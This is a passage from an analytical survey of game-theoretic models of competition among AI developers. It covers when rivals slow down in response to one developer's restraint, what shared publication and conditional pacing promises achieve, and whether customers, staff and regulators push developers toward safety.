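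Gan calls the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. It equals H′(x)/τ(x), where H′(x) is the hazard added by a small increase in the research share, per unit of that share, and τ(x) is the number of months saved, also per unit. The racing condition then follows in three steps:

1. A developer raises its research share by a small amount dx. This saves τdx months and adds H′dx/N to the industry's hazard.
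2. Each month saved is worth r to the developer because it discounts the future. It also improves the developer's odds. When all are level, an extra month's lead raises p by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the expected reward, Π/N + B, gives κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.
3. The developer stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the gain. Dividing both by the months saved and multiplying by N gives

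V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In the baseline, N is 3 and Π is three times B, so π is 0.5. The right side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, which would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points.

A rule that applies to every developer changes the calculation because they all arrive at the same time. Some developer wins the prize however fast the industry moves, so discounting is the only reason to hurry. The industry as a whole also takes the full hazard into account, so it should keep slowing down until V has fallen to r.

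| Situation | Value of a month at which developers stop slowing down | Baseline (percent a month) | Research share (percent) | Chance of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Developers choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | Nr | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| A common rule binds all | r | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

Gan didn't measure κ, so these figures don't establish that the prize is the main reason developers race. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research and chose the κ that would make them do so. In the model, V is 8.3 percent a month at that share. Discounting and each firm's neglect of the danger it creates for others account for only 0.75 of that, so the contest has to account for the rest. The 7.5 is how strong the reward for speed would have to be if everything else in the model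 were right.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan calculates outcomes for near-total restraint by one developer and for two milder cases. The arrival times in this table follow from Gan's formula for T(x).

| Restrained developer's research share (percent) | Rivals' research share (percent) | Rivals arrive after (months) | Chance of catastrophe, one restrained (percent) | Chance of catastrophe, all restrained (percent) | Share of the common rule's benefit (percent) |
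|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no restraint) | 50 | 18.0 | 75 | 75 | – |
| 10 | 46 | 18.5 | 68 | 52 | 30 |
| 5 | 44 | 18.7 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.06 | 35 | 20.1 | 57 | 6 | 27 |

A fall from 50 to 35 percent slows the rivals by about a ninth, a delay of only about two months. The restrained developer arrives after 69 months, which leaves it about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

The chance of catastrophe still falls by 18 percentage points, mostly because the restrained developer is no longer dangerous itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance would have fallen to 61 percent, so their response accounts for only four of the 18 points. In the two milder cases, it accounts for only one or two points. In the example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, nearly all of the benefit came from rivals. The results differ because only the winner can cause a disaster in that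 model, whereas each of the three developers causes a third of the hazard in Gan's. A developer that was already much safer than its rivals would have less danger of its own to remove, so its restraint would achieve less than in Gan's model.

A voluntary pledge by all three developers would also fail in this model, because each would gain by speeding up again. If all three cut research to 0.06 percent, another month of delay would be worth 0.25 percent to the industry, far below the 8.3 percent that a racing developer requires.

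### Why rivals may slow down or speed up

The small response in Gan's calculation isn't a general result, and with other prizes it could go the other way. What matters is how the reward for being a month ahead changes when a competitor drops back. As a proportion of what a developer expects to receive, that reward is

κ × Πp(1 − p) / (Πp + B).

As a rival's chance of winning, p, rises from one in three towards one in two, p(1 − p) grows, which gives the rival a reason to speed up. But the rival also has more to lose, which increases the denominator and encourages it to slow down.

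When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π/B is above Gan's threshold of N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. The threshold is zero for two developers, so a single rival always slows a little, but it is 3 for three developers and 8 for four.

The threshold is different if a developer nearly leaves the race. With three developers, the remaining two slow down whenever the prize is larger than B. The table gives the reward for a month's lead at κ = 0.075, assuming, as in Gan's main results, that the value of a month rises with the research share.

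| Prize relative to B | Reward with three level developers (percent) | Reward after one has left (percent) | Rivals' response to slight restraint | Rivals' response to near-total restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 | Speed up | Speed up |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Speed up | No change |
| 3 (Gan's baseline) | 2.50 | 2.25 | No change | Slow down |
| 6 | 3.33 | 2.81 | Slow down | Slow down |

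A large prize makes rivals race faster to begin with, but in this model it also makes them more likely to ease off when a competitor drops out. This second effect weakens the usual argument that rivals won't slow down because the prize is so large. The rivals most likely to speed up are those that expect to do nearly as well without winning.

In the baseline, the rivals respond modestly because the reward falls by only a tenth, from 2.50 to 2.25 percent a month.

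### Racing at an expected loss

In some models, firms race even though they expect the result to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When there are enough competitors, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

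*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. It finds a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. Letting firms verify one another's research would slow the race during development, but could make its last phase less stable. Well-designed private liability would deter firms from deploying unsafe systems.

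A firm that races at an expected loss may still slow down if a rival does. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one company in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. The same model explains why no firm slows down on its own and why rivals would follow one that did. The commitment has to be convincing because a rival has little reason to adjust if it expects the slower firm to change its mind soon.

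### Publishing research instead of slowing down

In Gan's model, developers can escape the race without agreeing on a speed if they all publish their capability findings at once. They then work from one shared frontier, so a developer's research brings everyone's arrival forward together and doesn't affect who wins the prize.

Publishing also makes each developer take the whole danger into account. With N developers, one developer's research moves the shared frontier 1/N as far as it would move if all of them did the same. The arrival date and the total hazard both change by that fraction, so each developer weighs them against each other exactly as a common rule would. The developers stop slowing down at V = r, and their average research share falls from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. Removing only the reward for speed would leave the share at 0.33 percent.

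Gan notes that real open-source releases fall short of this ideal in three ways:

- **Releases come late.** A developer that publishes after three months has a three-month lead, which at Gan's κ improves its odds against each rival by a quarter.
- **Some research stays private.** This gives the developer a reason to speed up again.
- **Foreign rivals can read the findings too.** The model leaves them out.

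The result also requires every developer to take part. One that published alone could simply help its rivals go faster.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The developers in Gan's model choose a research share once and can never change it, so a rival has no chance to see whether a competitor's restraint lasts, match it for a while and then stop. Gan acknowledges that developers' speed could change if they could adjust their strategies over time or observe who is ahead. The modest move from 50 to 35 percent is therefore a rival's response to a competitor's permanent choice, and it doesn't show how the rival would respond to an offer of mutual restraint.

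The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals that gives the number "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain. Gan also tries 25 percent, a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and again adjusts κ so that developers put half their computing power into research.

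With the lower risk, a racing developer accepts another month of delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by 1.7 percent, instead of 8.3 percent. That is still almost seven times the cut a common rule requires. The prize for speed also explains less of the race. If Gan removes the prize first, this closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule in the 75 percent case, and 69 percent of it in the 25 percent case. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, removing the prize afterwards closes only 39 and 20 percent. The averages across the two orders are 65 and 44 percent, so in the lower-risk case the larger part of the gap comes from developers ignoring the danger they create for others. Below a risk of about 12 percent, that neglect and ordinary discounting would be enough to make them race at least as fast, even without the prize.

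Gan calculates the effect of one developer's restraint only for the 75 percent case. In the 25 percent case, if one developer adopted the common rule's research share and its rivals didn't respond, the chance of catastrophe would fall to between 18 and 19 percent. The common rule would lower it to about 4 percent.

Another uncertain input is how much danger a month of safety research prevents. Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development. Amodei argues that waiting is more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. A rival that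 agreed would have more reason to slow down than one that thought the time would be wasted.

Finally, every developer in Gan's race spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. A developer that slows down uses its spare chips to serve customers, but the income doesn't count towards its payoff. If it did, developers would lose less by slowing down, whether they went first or followed a rival. Letting developers use the spare chips for safety research would reduce the danger directly, but it might not slow the race, since developers in Gan's race tend to speed up when all of them do more safety research.

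## The view that rivals will slow down if a leading developer does

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep it, so none of them can offer to slow down if the others will. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis came close to such an offer in his answer about a pause, and Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh infer from these remarks that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

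Amodei and Hassabis were speaking on different panels, though. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Amodei was agreeing with a milder suggestion from Hassabis, a "slightly slower pace". Neither was talking only about the other's company. In the fuller reply printed in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Hassabis said that a pause by one company or even one nation would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei's doubts about an agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down" concern geopolitical adversaries, not Google DeepMind. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work that out.

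Fudenberg and Koh's results below assume that each firm sees at once what the other does. Delay, secrecy and distrust all weaken them.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same steady rate until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can never start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate, λ, which depends only on the technology level of the more advanced firm and drops to zero once both have stopped.

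A firm that continues for another moment gains some profit growth and runs the risk λ. Suppose the firms are level, and one of them imagines that its rival will stay exactly where it is. There is a first level at which continuing would add no more to its profit than it puts at risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that this level is a ceiling, although the belief behind it is mistaken, since the rival is in fact still moving. Their proof has three steps:

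1. Suppose one firm has already stopped and the other reaches the ceiling. Its rival really is standing still now, so continuing isn't worth the risk, and it stops.
2. Suppose both firms are still active at the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees this, finds itself in the position just described and stops too. The first firm can therefore end the danger by stopping.
3. Continuing can't be better than that. It would be a mistake even if the rival stood still, and the rival may in fact advance, which would lower the firm's profit and could prolong the danger. So neither firm goes past the ceiling.

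A footnote extends the argument to more than two firms. The last active firm would stop at the ceiling, so the second-to-last knows that the race will end if it stops, and the same reasoning works back to the first. This requires each firm to be able to see every other firm stop.

There is also a lower bound, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never makes a firm's own further progress less valuable relative to its profit. The last firm to stop therefore always has at least as much reason to continue as a firm with no real competitor.

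One of their examples shows how far apart these levels can be. Progress increases the size of a firm's prize at a rate of 30 percent per unit of technology and also increases the firm's share at its rival's expense. When the firms are level, the two effects together raise profit at a rate of 80 percent per unit. The hazard starts at 20 percent per unit and grows at a rate of 40 percent. With these illustrative numbers, the formulas give the following results.

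| Situation | Level at which development ends | Chance of disaster by then (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The firms choose one stopping point together | 1.0 | 22 |
| Lower bound for any equilibrium | 1.9 | 44 |
| One firm stops at 1.0 and its rival then stops when it likes | 2.3 | 54 |
| Ceiling for any equilibrium | 3.5 | 78 |

If one firm stops at 1.0, its rival continues only to 2.3, because it has already won much of the first firm's share and has less reason to go further. This shortens the race by about a third compared with the ceiling. But stopping that early isn't in the first firm's interest. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these values, both firms continue to 3.5 and stop there together. Although each would respond to the other's restraint, they stop much later than they would under a binding agreement.

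The hazard also has to become large enough to create a ceiling. A constant hazard of less than 80 percent per unit would not create one, and a constant hazard of 80 percent or more would make both firms stop immediately.

The result depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing models remain dangerous, a case Fudenberg and Koh consider, stopping prevents only further increases in risk. The firms then compare profit growth with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it is rising, and r is the discount rate. In the example, this ratio never exceeds 40 percent, so the ceiling disappears. A higher level of risk can prolong such a race, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

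*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similarly bleak result. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, and a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. By contrast, the size of the danger matters under Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to stop as well.

### When firms can slow down and speed up again

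Developers can resume work after a pause, and the ceiling no longer holds if they do. The threat to resume could support an earlier stop or prolong a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose any speed from zero to one at every moment.

The model also includes a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions. It rises at a fixed speed g, slower than development at full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but there may be a hazard whenever it is above. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, so if both firms do this, each firm's profit grows at α − β.

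Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- If they are level and below the safety threshold, they race up to it.
- If they are level and on the threshold, they both advance at speed g, which keeps them on it.
- If they are level and slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
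- If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level. The leader does whatever is best for itself, given that its rival is catching up.

Suppose the firms start level and on the threshold. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the hazard be the same at every distance above the threshold. (When it rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.) The value of a firm, in years of current profit, is then

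- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race
- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace.

Pacing is worth more if the hazard λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 4 percent a year, the cutoff is 2 percent a year.

The higher cutoff is (1 − g)α, the rate of profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If its rival's speed doesn't depend on what it does, the firm gets nothing in return. If the rival slows down as well, the firm avoids a loss of (1 − g)β, which is why the lower cutoff contains α − β. With α at 6 percent and β at 2 percent, the higher cutoff is 3 percent a year. The table adds a discount rate of 10 percent.

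| Hazard (percent a year) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Value of racing beside a firm that always paces | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 | Racing only |
| 2.5 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 4 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 11.1 | Pacing only |

At 1 percent, the view that rivals keep racing regardless is correct. Each firm can secure the value of racing by going at full speed, whatever the other does, so no equilibrium can give either firm less. Fudenberg and Koh prove that perpetual racing is then the only possible outcome, whatever threats and promises the firms make, provided that r + λ is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). The right side is 10 percent here, so the condition holds.

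At 2.5 percent, both firms would be better off if they both paced, but either both pacing or both racing can last. A firm that expects its rival to race forever should race too.

At 4 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead and at the threshold would rather wait there until its rival catches up, even if the rival never intends to slow down.

Under the pacing strategy, two level firms facing a 2.5 percent hazard wait for safety only if they are less than about 0.7 years of full-speed development above the threshold. Beyond that, both race, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to the hazard. At a 4 percent hazard, the limit is about 2.2 years. A developer that calls for restraint after capabilities have moved well ahead of safety may therefore fail to persuade even rivals that would have agreed earlier.

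The best form of cooperation for the firms is also not always safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms are patient enough that r + λ < α, both can do better by taking turns developing at a risky level than by pacing.

### What a firm gains by pausing alone

If a firm pauses and its rival doesn't, the rival takes the lead, and its choices then determine the danger to both firms. The rival still has its own profits to protect. It can wait for the safety threshold to catch up and then stay within it, and in equilibrium it won't accept an outcome worth less to it than doing so. Because a disaster would hit both firms, the rival's efforts to avoid one also protect the firm that paused.

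Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to derive a minimum payoff for each firm that holds in every equilibrium. They then apply the argument repeatedly. If both firms can count on the minimum later, the rival gains more from being careful now, which raises the minimum for a firm that pauses today. The minimum also limits the probability of disaster by any given date, because firms facing near-certain disaster could not expect a payoff that high.

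The result holds only if the firms start level on the safety threshold, safety advances at more than half of full speed, and r is greater than α. Even then, for a very short pause, the formula guarantees a firm only (r − α)/(r + β) of what it could secure by racing, which is a third with the values of α, β and r used above. Pausing alone can therefore guarantee a firm more than racing only if the danger is severe enough to make racing worth little, and it never does so below the lower cutoff.

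### Conditional and unconditional restraint

A promise to slow down if others do can work even when an unconditional promise would not. Suppose the hazard is 2.5 percent and one firm announces that it will keep to the safe pace whatever happens. Its rival would be worth 12.5 years of profit if it matched that pace and 13.3 if it raced. The rival therefore races, and the restrained firm's value falls to 8.7 years of profit.

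Suppose the firm promises to pace for as long as its rival does, and to race if the rival ever stops. A rival that sees no chance of racing alone will pace, because it gets 12.5 if both pace and 11.8 if both race. This is the grim trigger from the Careful/Fast example. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff, the threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. Either promise would lead the rival to pace at a hazard of 4 percent, but neither would change its behavior at 1 percent.

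*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in a model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For each state, the paper calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for the state to pause if its rival pauses, and how bad it must be for the state to pause even if its rival races. In the case the paper calls the Trust world, each state wants to pause if the other does but fears pausing alone, much like Fudenberg and Koh's firms at a hazard of 2.5 percent. A promise to pause if the other does is useful here because it removes the risk of pausing alone, provided each state can check on the other.

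In the Subversion scenario, the leader fears a catastrophe enough to pause, but the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader's pause then makes the rival more likely to overtake without slowing the rival down.

The two models give opposite results for close races. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level, because a small burst of speed can then decide who wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader is more willing to wait when its lead is small, because its rival will soon draw level and the two can start pacing together. At a hazard of 2.5 percent, a leader on the safety threshold waits if its lead is less than about 4.2 years of full-speed development, and otherwise races. Much of the difference comes from the prize, since Roussel and colleagues' states compete for a single victory, while Fudenberg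 and Koh's firms earn profits throughout and lose only part of them by falling behind. Which model fits AI developers better depends on whether the first to build a much stronger system could permanently shut out the others.

A leader can also slow down first without committing to do so permanently. Suppose it is at the threshold and one year of full-speed development ahead, with the hazard still at 2.5 percent. If it races, it is worth 11.8 years of current profit. If it waits two years for its rival to catch up, it is worth 12.3 if the rival then paces, and 11.7 if the rival keeps racing and the leader rejoins the race as soon as they are level. Waiting therefore risks about 1 percent of the leader's value for a possible gain of 4 percent, which is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least an 18 percent chance that the rival will pace too.

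During those two years, the rival goes at full speed whether or not it means to cooperate, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower. Only once the two are level does it become clear whether the rival will slow down too, so anyone who sees it speeding before then might wrongly conclude that the leader's restraint has failed.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing commitment by one firm is enough to slow its rivals, even if the commitment is unconditional.

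One weakness of conditional promises is that a firm never has to act on them if the condition isn't met. *Hassabis on the future of AI* quotes the writer Robert Wright, who called Hassabis's answer at Davos "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected every other company to agree. An offer to two or three named competitors, with a limit that outsiders could measure, would be easier to test than a promise that depends on the whole world, and would soon show whether the firm was serious.

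### What the models assume about the firms

The number of firms matters more when stopping isn't permanent. The argument for permanent stops extends to any number of firms, but the results about pacing cover only two. Because the most advanced firm alone determines the danger, two firms that paced together would achieve little if a third raced past them. Amodei and Hassabis expressed a similar worry about other countries.

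The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their income. If they also cared about harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain. But the models assume that a disaster would ruin every firm, so a catastrophe that killed many people but left the developers in business would give these firms no reason to hold back.

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't affect the speed of safety progress, g. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress widens the range of hazards at which pacing is an equilibrium. If one developer's published research raised g from 0.5 to 0.75, the hazard cutoffs in the example would fall from 2 and 3 percent to 1 and 1.5 percent. At a hazard of 2.5 percent, a rival that would previously have raced against a firm that always paced would now pace too. Safety investment could therefore lead rivals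 to show restraint, but the model doesn't address whether a firm would find it worthwhile to pay for research that helps its rival equally.

Finally, both firms in the model know the hazard and agree on it, while real developers do neither. A developer that put the hazard at 4 percent a year would be willing to go slowly if its rival did, but a rival that put it at 1 percent would race whatever the first developer offered.

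## The view that a safety leader raises the standard for everyone

The "race to the top" argument holds that customers, employees and governments will reward the safest developer, so the others will have to catch up on safety even if they care only about profit. The argument doesn't depend on convincing rivals of the danger, which matters because a rival that thinks the danger is small will race no matter what another developer offers it.

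Anthropic lists this idea among its company values. *Making AI systems you can rely on* says the company wants developers to have to compete on safety and security, and adds that "the market agrees". When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that it had hoped the first version would encourage other companies to write similar policies, which might then become industry standards or inform laws. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, Amodei argues that the way Anthropic competes in the market can set off a race among developers on safety.

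Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, had examined most of these forces earlier and were less hopeful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), they argued that markets, liability law and regulation all give companies reasons to make safe products, but that these reasons appear weaker in AI than in other industries. Competition can weaken them further by rewarding speed. Many companies would prefer less risk, but each may fall behind if it alone takes the time to reduce it.

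How much a developer loses by putting safety ahead of speed depends on the advantage of being first, which Askell and colleagues don't assume exists. Companies that enter a market later can build on the pioneer's research and know more about what customers want. If these benefits outweigh those of being early, developers have little reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

### Customers who pay for reliability

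If customers know how safe each product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. A company that releases unsafe products also risks its reputation. A safer developer could therefore take customers from its rivals until they made their own products safer.

Askell and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this mechanism. Customers can't inspect a complex AI model any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software, so they may not know which developer deserves the higher price. Some of the harm from an unsafe product also falls on people who didn't buy it. The possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' owners.

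*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which customers do notice accidents. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the mistake damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

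The agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower an agency's costs, which lets it take sales from its competitors. The agency counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. According to Tsoy's formulas, an agency values a cut in its costs more highly than the industry does by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

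where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With three agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is 1.67. If the cost of accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, each agency ends up with 29 percent more data than would maximize joint profit.

Competition makes all the agencies safer than a cartel would, but one agency's spending doesn't lead the others to spend more. Tsoy uses an approximation in which each agency's best investment doesn't depend on its competitors' investments. Without the approximation, an agency would invest slightly less when a competitor invested more, because it would lose sales to the safer competitor and have fewer sales on which to save money by reducing accidents.

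The provider in this model corresponds to a frontier developer, and it may invest too little in safety. It benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates with each agency, so it receives only part of the value it creates. Suppose it charges a subscription and can bargain for half of that value. If the effect of its safety data on the agencies' products grows with the square root of the amount collected, the provider collects only a quarter of the amount that would maximize the industry's profit. The agencies would gain by paying it to collect more, but they bargain separately, and each would benefit from the others' payments whether or not it paid.

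Extra safety spending by the provider may not make the final products safer. As long as the agencies do some safety training themselves, they cut it by exactly as much as the provider's work improves their products. Total safety rises only after the provider has done so much that the agencies stop their own training.

Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and finds that competition lowers their fees without changing their safety investment. But in that version, agencies make preliminary agreements with providers before the providers decide how much to invest, so a provider can't attract customers by being safer. The race-to-the-top argument depends on providers being able to do that, so the result isn't strong evidence against it.

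Other assumptions that favor safety are that more safety data always reduces accidents and never makes the AI model less useful, that the agencies are alike, and that AI doesn't give any of them enough of an advantage to drive the others out of business.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the mechanism is much weaker for them. A travel agency can compare how often two chatbots give bad advice, but it can't learn from experience which developer is less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened. Even if it knew which developer was safer, buying from that one wouldn't protect it from the other. It would also pay only for the small share of the protection that it receives itself, since everyone else would get theirs for free. Customers can therefore reward a developer for reliable answers without caring whether its next model might escape human control.

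### Early releases and waiting for a rival

Reputation and liability should also discourage companies from releasing an AI system before they know it is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when they do. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release a system now or test it privately and decide later. A safe system earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a disaster for which the firm pays only part of the cost. Release reveals for certain whether a system is safe. A private test may miss an unsafe system but never flags a safe one.

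A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when the other firm arrives. This advantage can lead both firms to release early even if an early release loses money on average and both would earn more by waiting.

For example, suppose that each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, that a firm's liability for an unsafe system equals its profit from a safe one, and that private tests are perfect. The two systems are similar, with a correlation of 0.8 between their risks. The table shows what a firm gains by releasing early, as a percentage of one period's profit from serving the whole market with a safe system.

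| Market share the first firm keeps (percent) | Gain from releasing early if the rival waits | Gain from releasing early if the rival does too | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −6 | −1 | Both wait |
| 70 | −2 | +3 | Both wait or both release early |
| 80 | +2 | +7 | Both release early |

Releasing early is more attractive when the rival does it too, because the two firms then split the market and each bears only half of the expected loss. In the middle row, a firm wants to do whatever its rival does. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. A leader that convincingly committed to more testing could stop such a race if the rival learned of the commitment before deciding. In the bottom row, the rival would release early despite the commitment.

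Competition can also lead firms to wait for each other. Suppose two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, so each firm can learn whether its own system is safe by watching the other's release. Each system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, private tests catch three in four unsafe systems, and the first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market. If one firm releases early while the other waits, the first can expect to earn 4 percent of a period's profit and the second 16 percent. If both wait, each can expect about 7 percent. Neither firm wants to release first, although an early release by one would raise their combined profit from about 14 to 20 percent.

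That kind of delay costs the firms money but may be good for the public. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to release early.

Both results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent any further harm. A public release can then test whether a system is safe while limiting the harm if it isn't. If the first disaster were irreversible, a firm would have no reason to use a release as a test, and its rival might not survive to learn from it. The model also doesn't let firms choose how safe their systems are, so it can show when a careful firm's example could affect the timing of a rival's release, but not whether it would affect the rival's safety budget.

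### Staff who prefer a safer employer

Companies compete for researchers as well as customers. If researchers prefer to work for a developer with a good safety record, its rivals may have to improve their own records to hire and keep them. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells job seekers that the race to the top is one of the company's values.

Askell and colleagues point out that technology workers have already shown that they care about the social effects of what they build. Staff may also be better judges of safety than customers, because they can see some of a company's safety work from the inside. Unlike customers, they may also care about catastrophes that would mostly harm other people.

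The models by Tsoy, by Choi and colleagues, and by Gan don't include staff, so they don't test this mechanism. The mechanism could also work in the opposite direction. If the researchers who care most about safety all moved to the leading safety company, its rivals would have fewer people arguing for caution, and their remaining researchers might not demand it.

### Regulators who copy the leader

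A law can make rivals adopt a safety practice even if neither their customers nor their staff ask for it. Of the four mechanisms, regulation is therefore the most promising for catastrophic risks. Askell and colleagues describe Microsoft's call for facial recognition rules that would require companies to invest in safeguards. Without such rules, a company that paid for safeguards might not recover the cost.

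A safety leader can help regulators by showing that a practice is affordable. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for some models, mainly to stop people from using those models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reports that it could do this alone at a reasonable cost. Rules in California, New York and the European Union drew on voluntary policies like Anthropic's, and they require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

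A rule's effect on safety depends on where it sets the minimum. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the agencies' products has no effect if the products already meet it. A stricter standard increases safety, but if it is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on.

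Regulation may also come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello. Anthropic acknowledges that government action has been slow, partly because politicians have prioritized competitiveness and growth.

The evidence a leader can offer is often unclear too. Anthropic had hoped that if its models reached a dangerous level of capability, it could use the test results to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models came close to some of these levels without clearly passing them. They did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

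A single company also can't demonstrate some safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND on protecting AI models from theft by the most capable states. RAND judged that such protection wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

A leader's influence can lower standards as well as raise them. When Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

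### Safety methods that rivals can use

A developer can also make safety cheaper for its rivals by publishing its methods. Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it shares safety research but generally doesn't publish work aimed at making models more capable. In his notes on that essay, Matuschak asks why other developers would take any notice of published safety work.

Rivals may follow a leader's safety work because some of it makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more valuable. Anthropic suggests that showing developers such benefits may encourage them to invest more in safety. But a method that makes models more profitable also increases the incentive to build the next one, and people in AI safety often debate whether this technique counted as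 safety research, as Anthropic believes it did.

The main objection to sharing even pure safety methods is that developers will use the extra safety to go faster, as Gan's three racing developers do. The table shows how much of the benefit they lose when all three raise their safety share from 5 percent of their computing power, or when their safety research becomes more productive. (The two figures for higher safety shares at an unchanged speed aren't in the paper but follow from its formulas.)

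| Change at all three developers | Capability research share after they respond (percent) | Chance of catastrophe at unchanged speed (percent) | Chance of catastrophe after they respond (percent) | Part of the benefit lost (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 | 75 | – |
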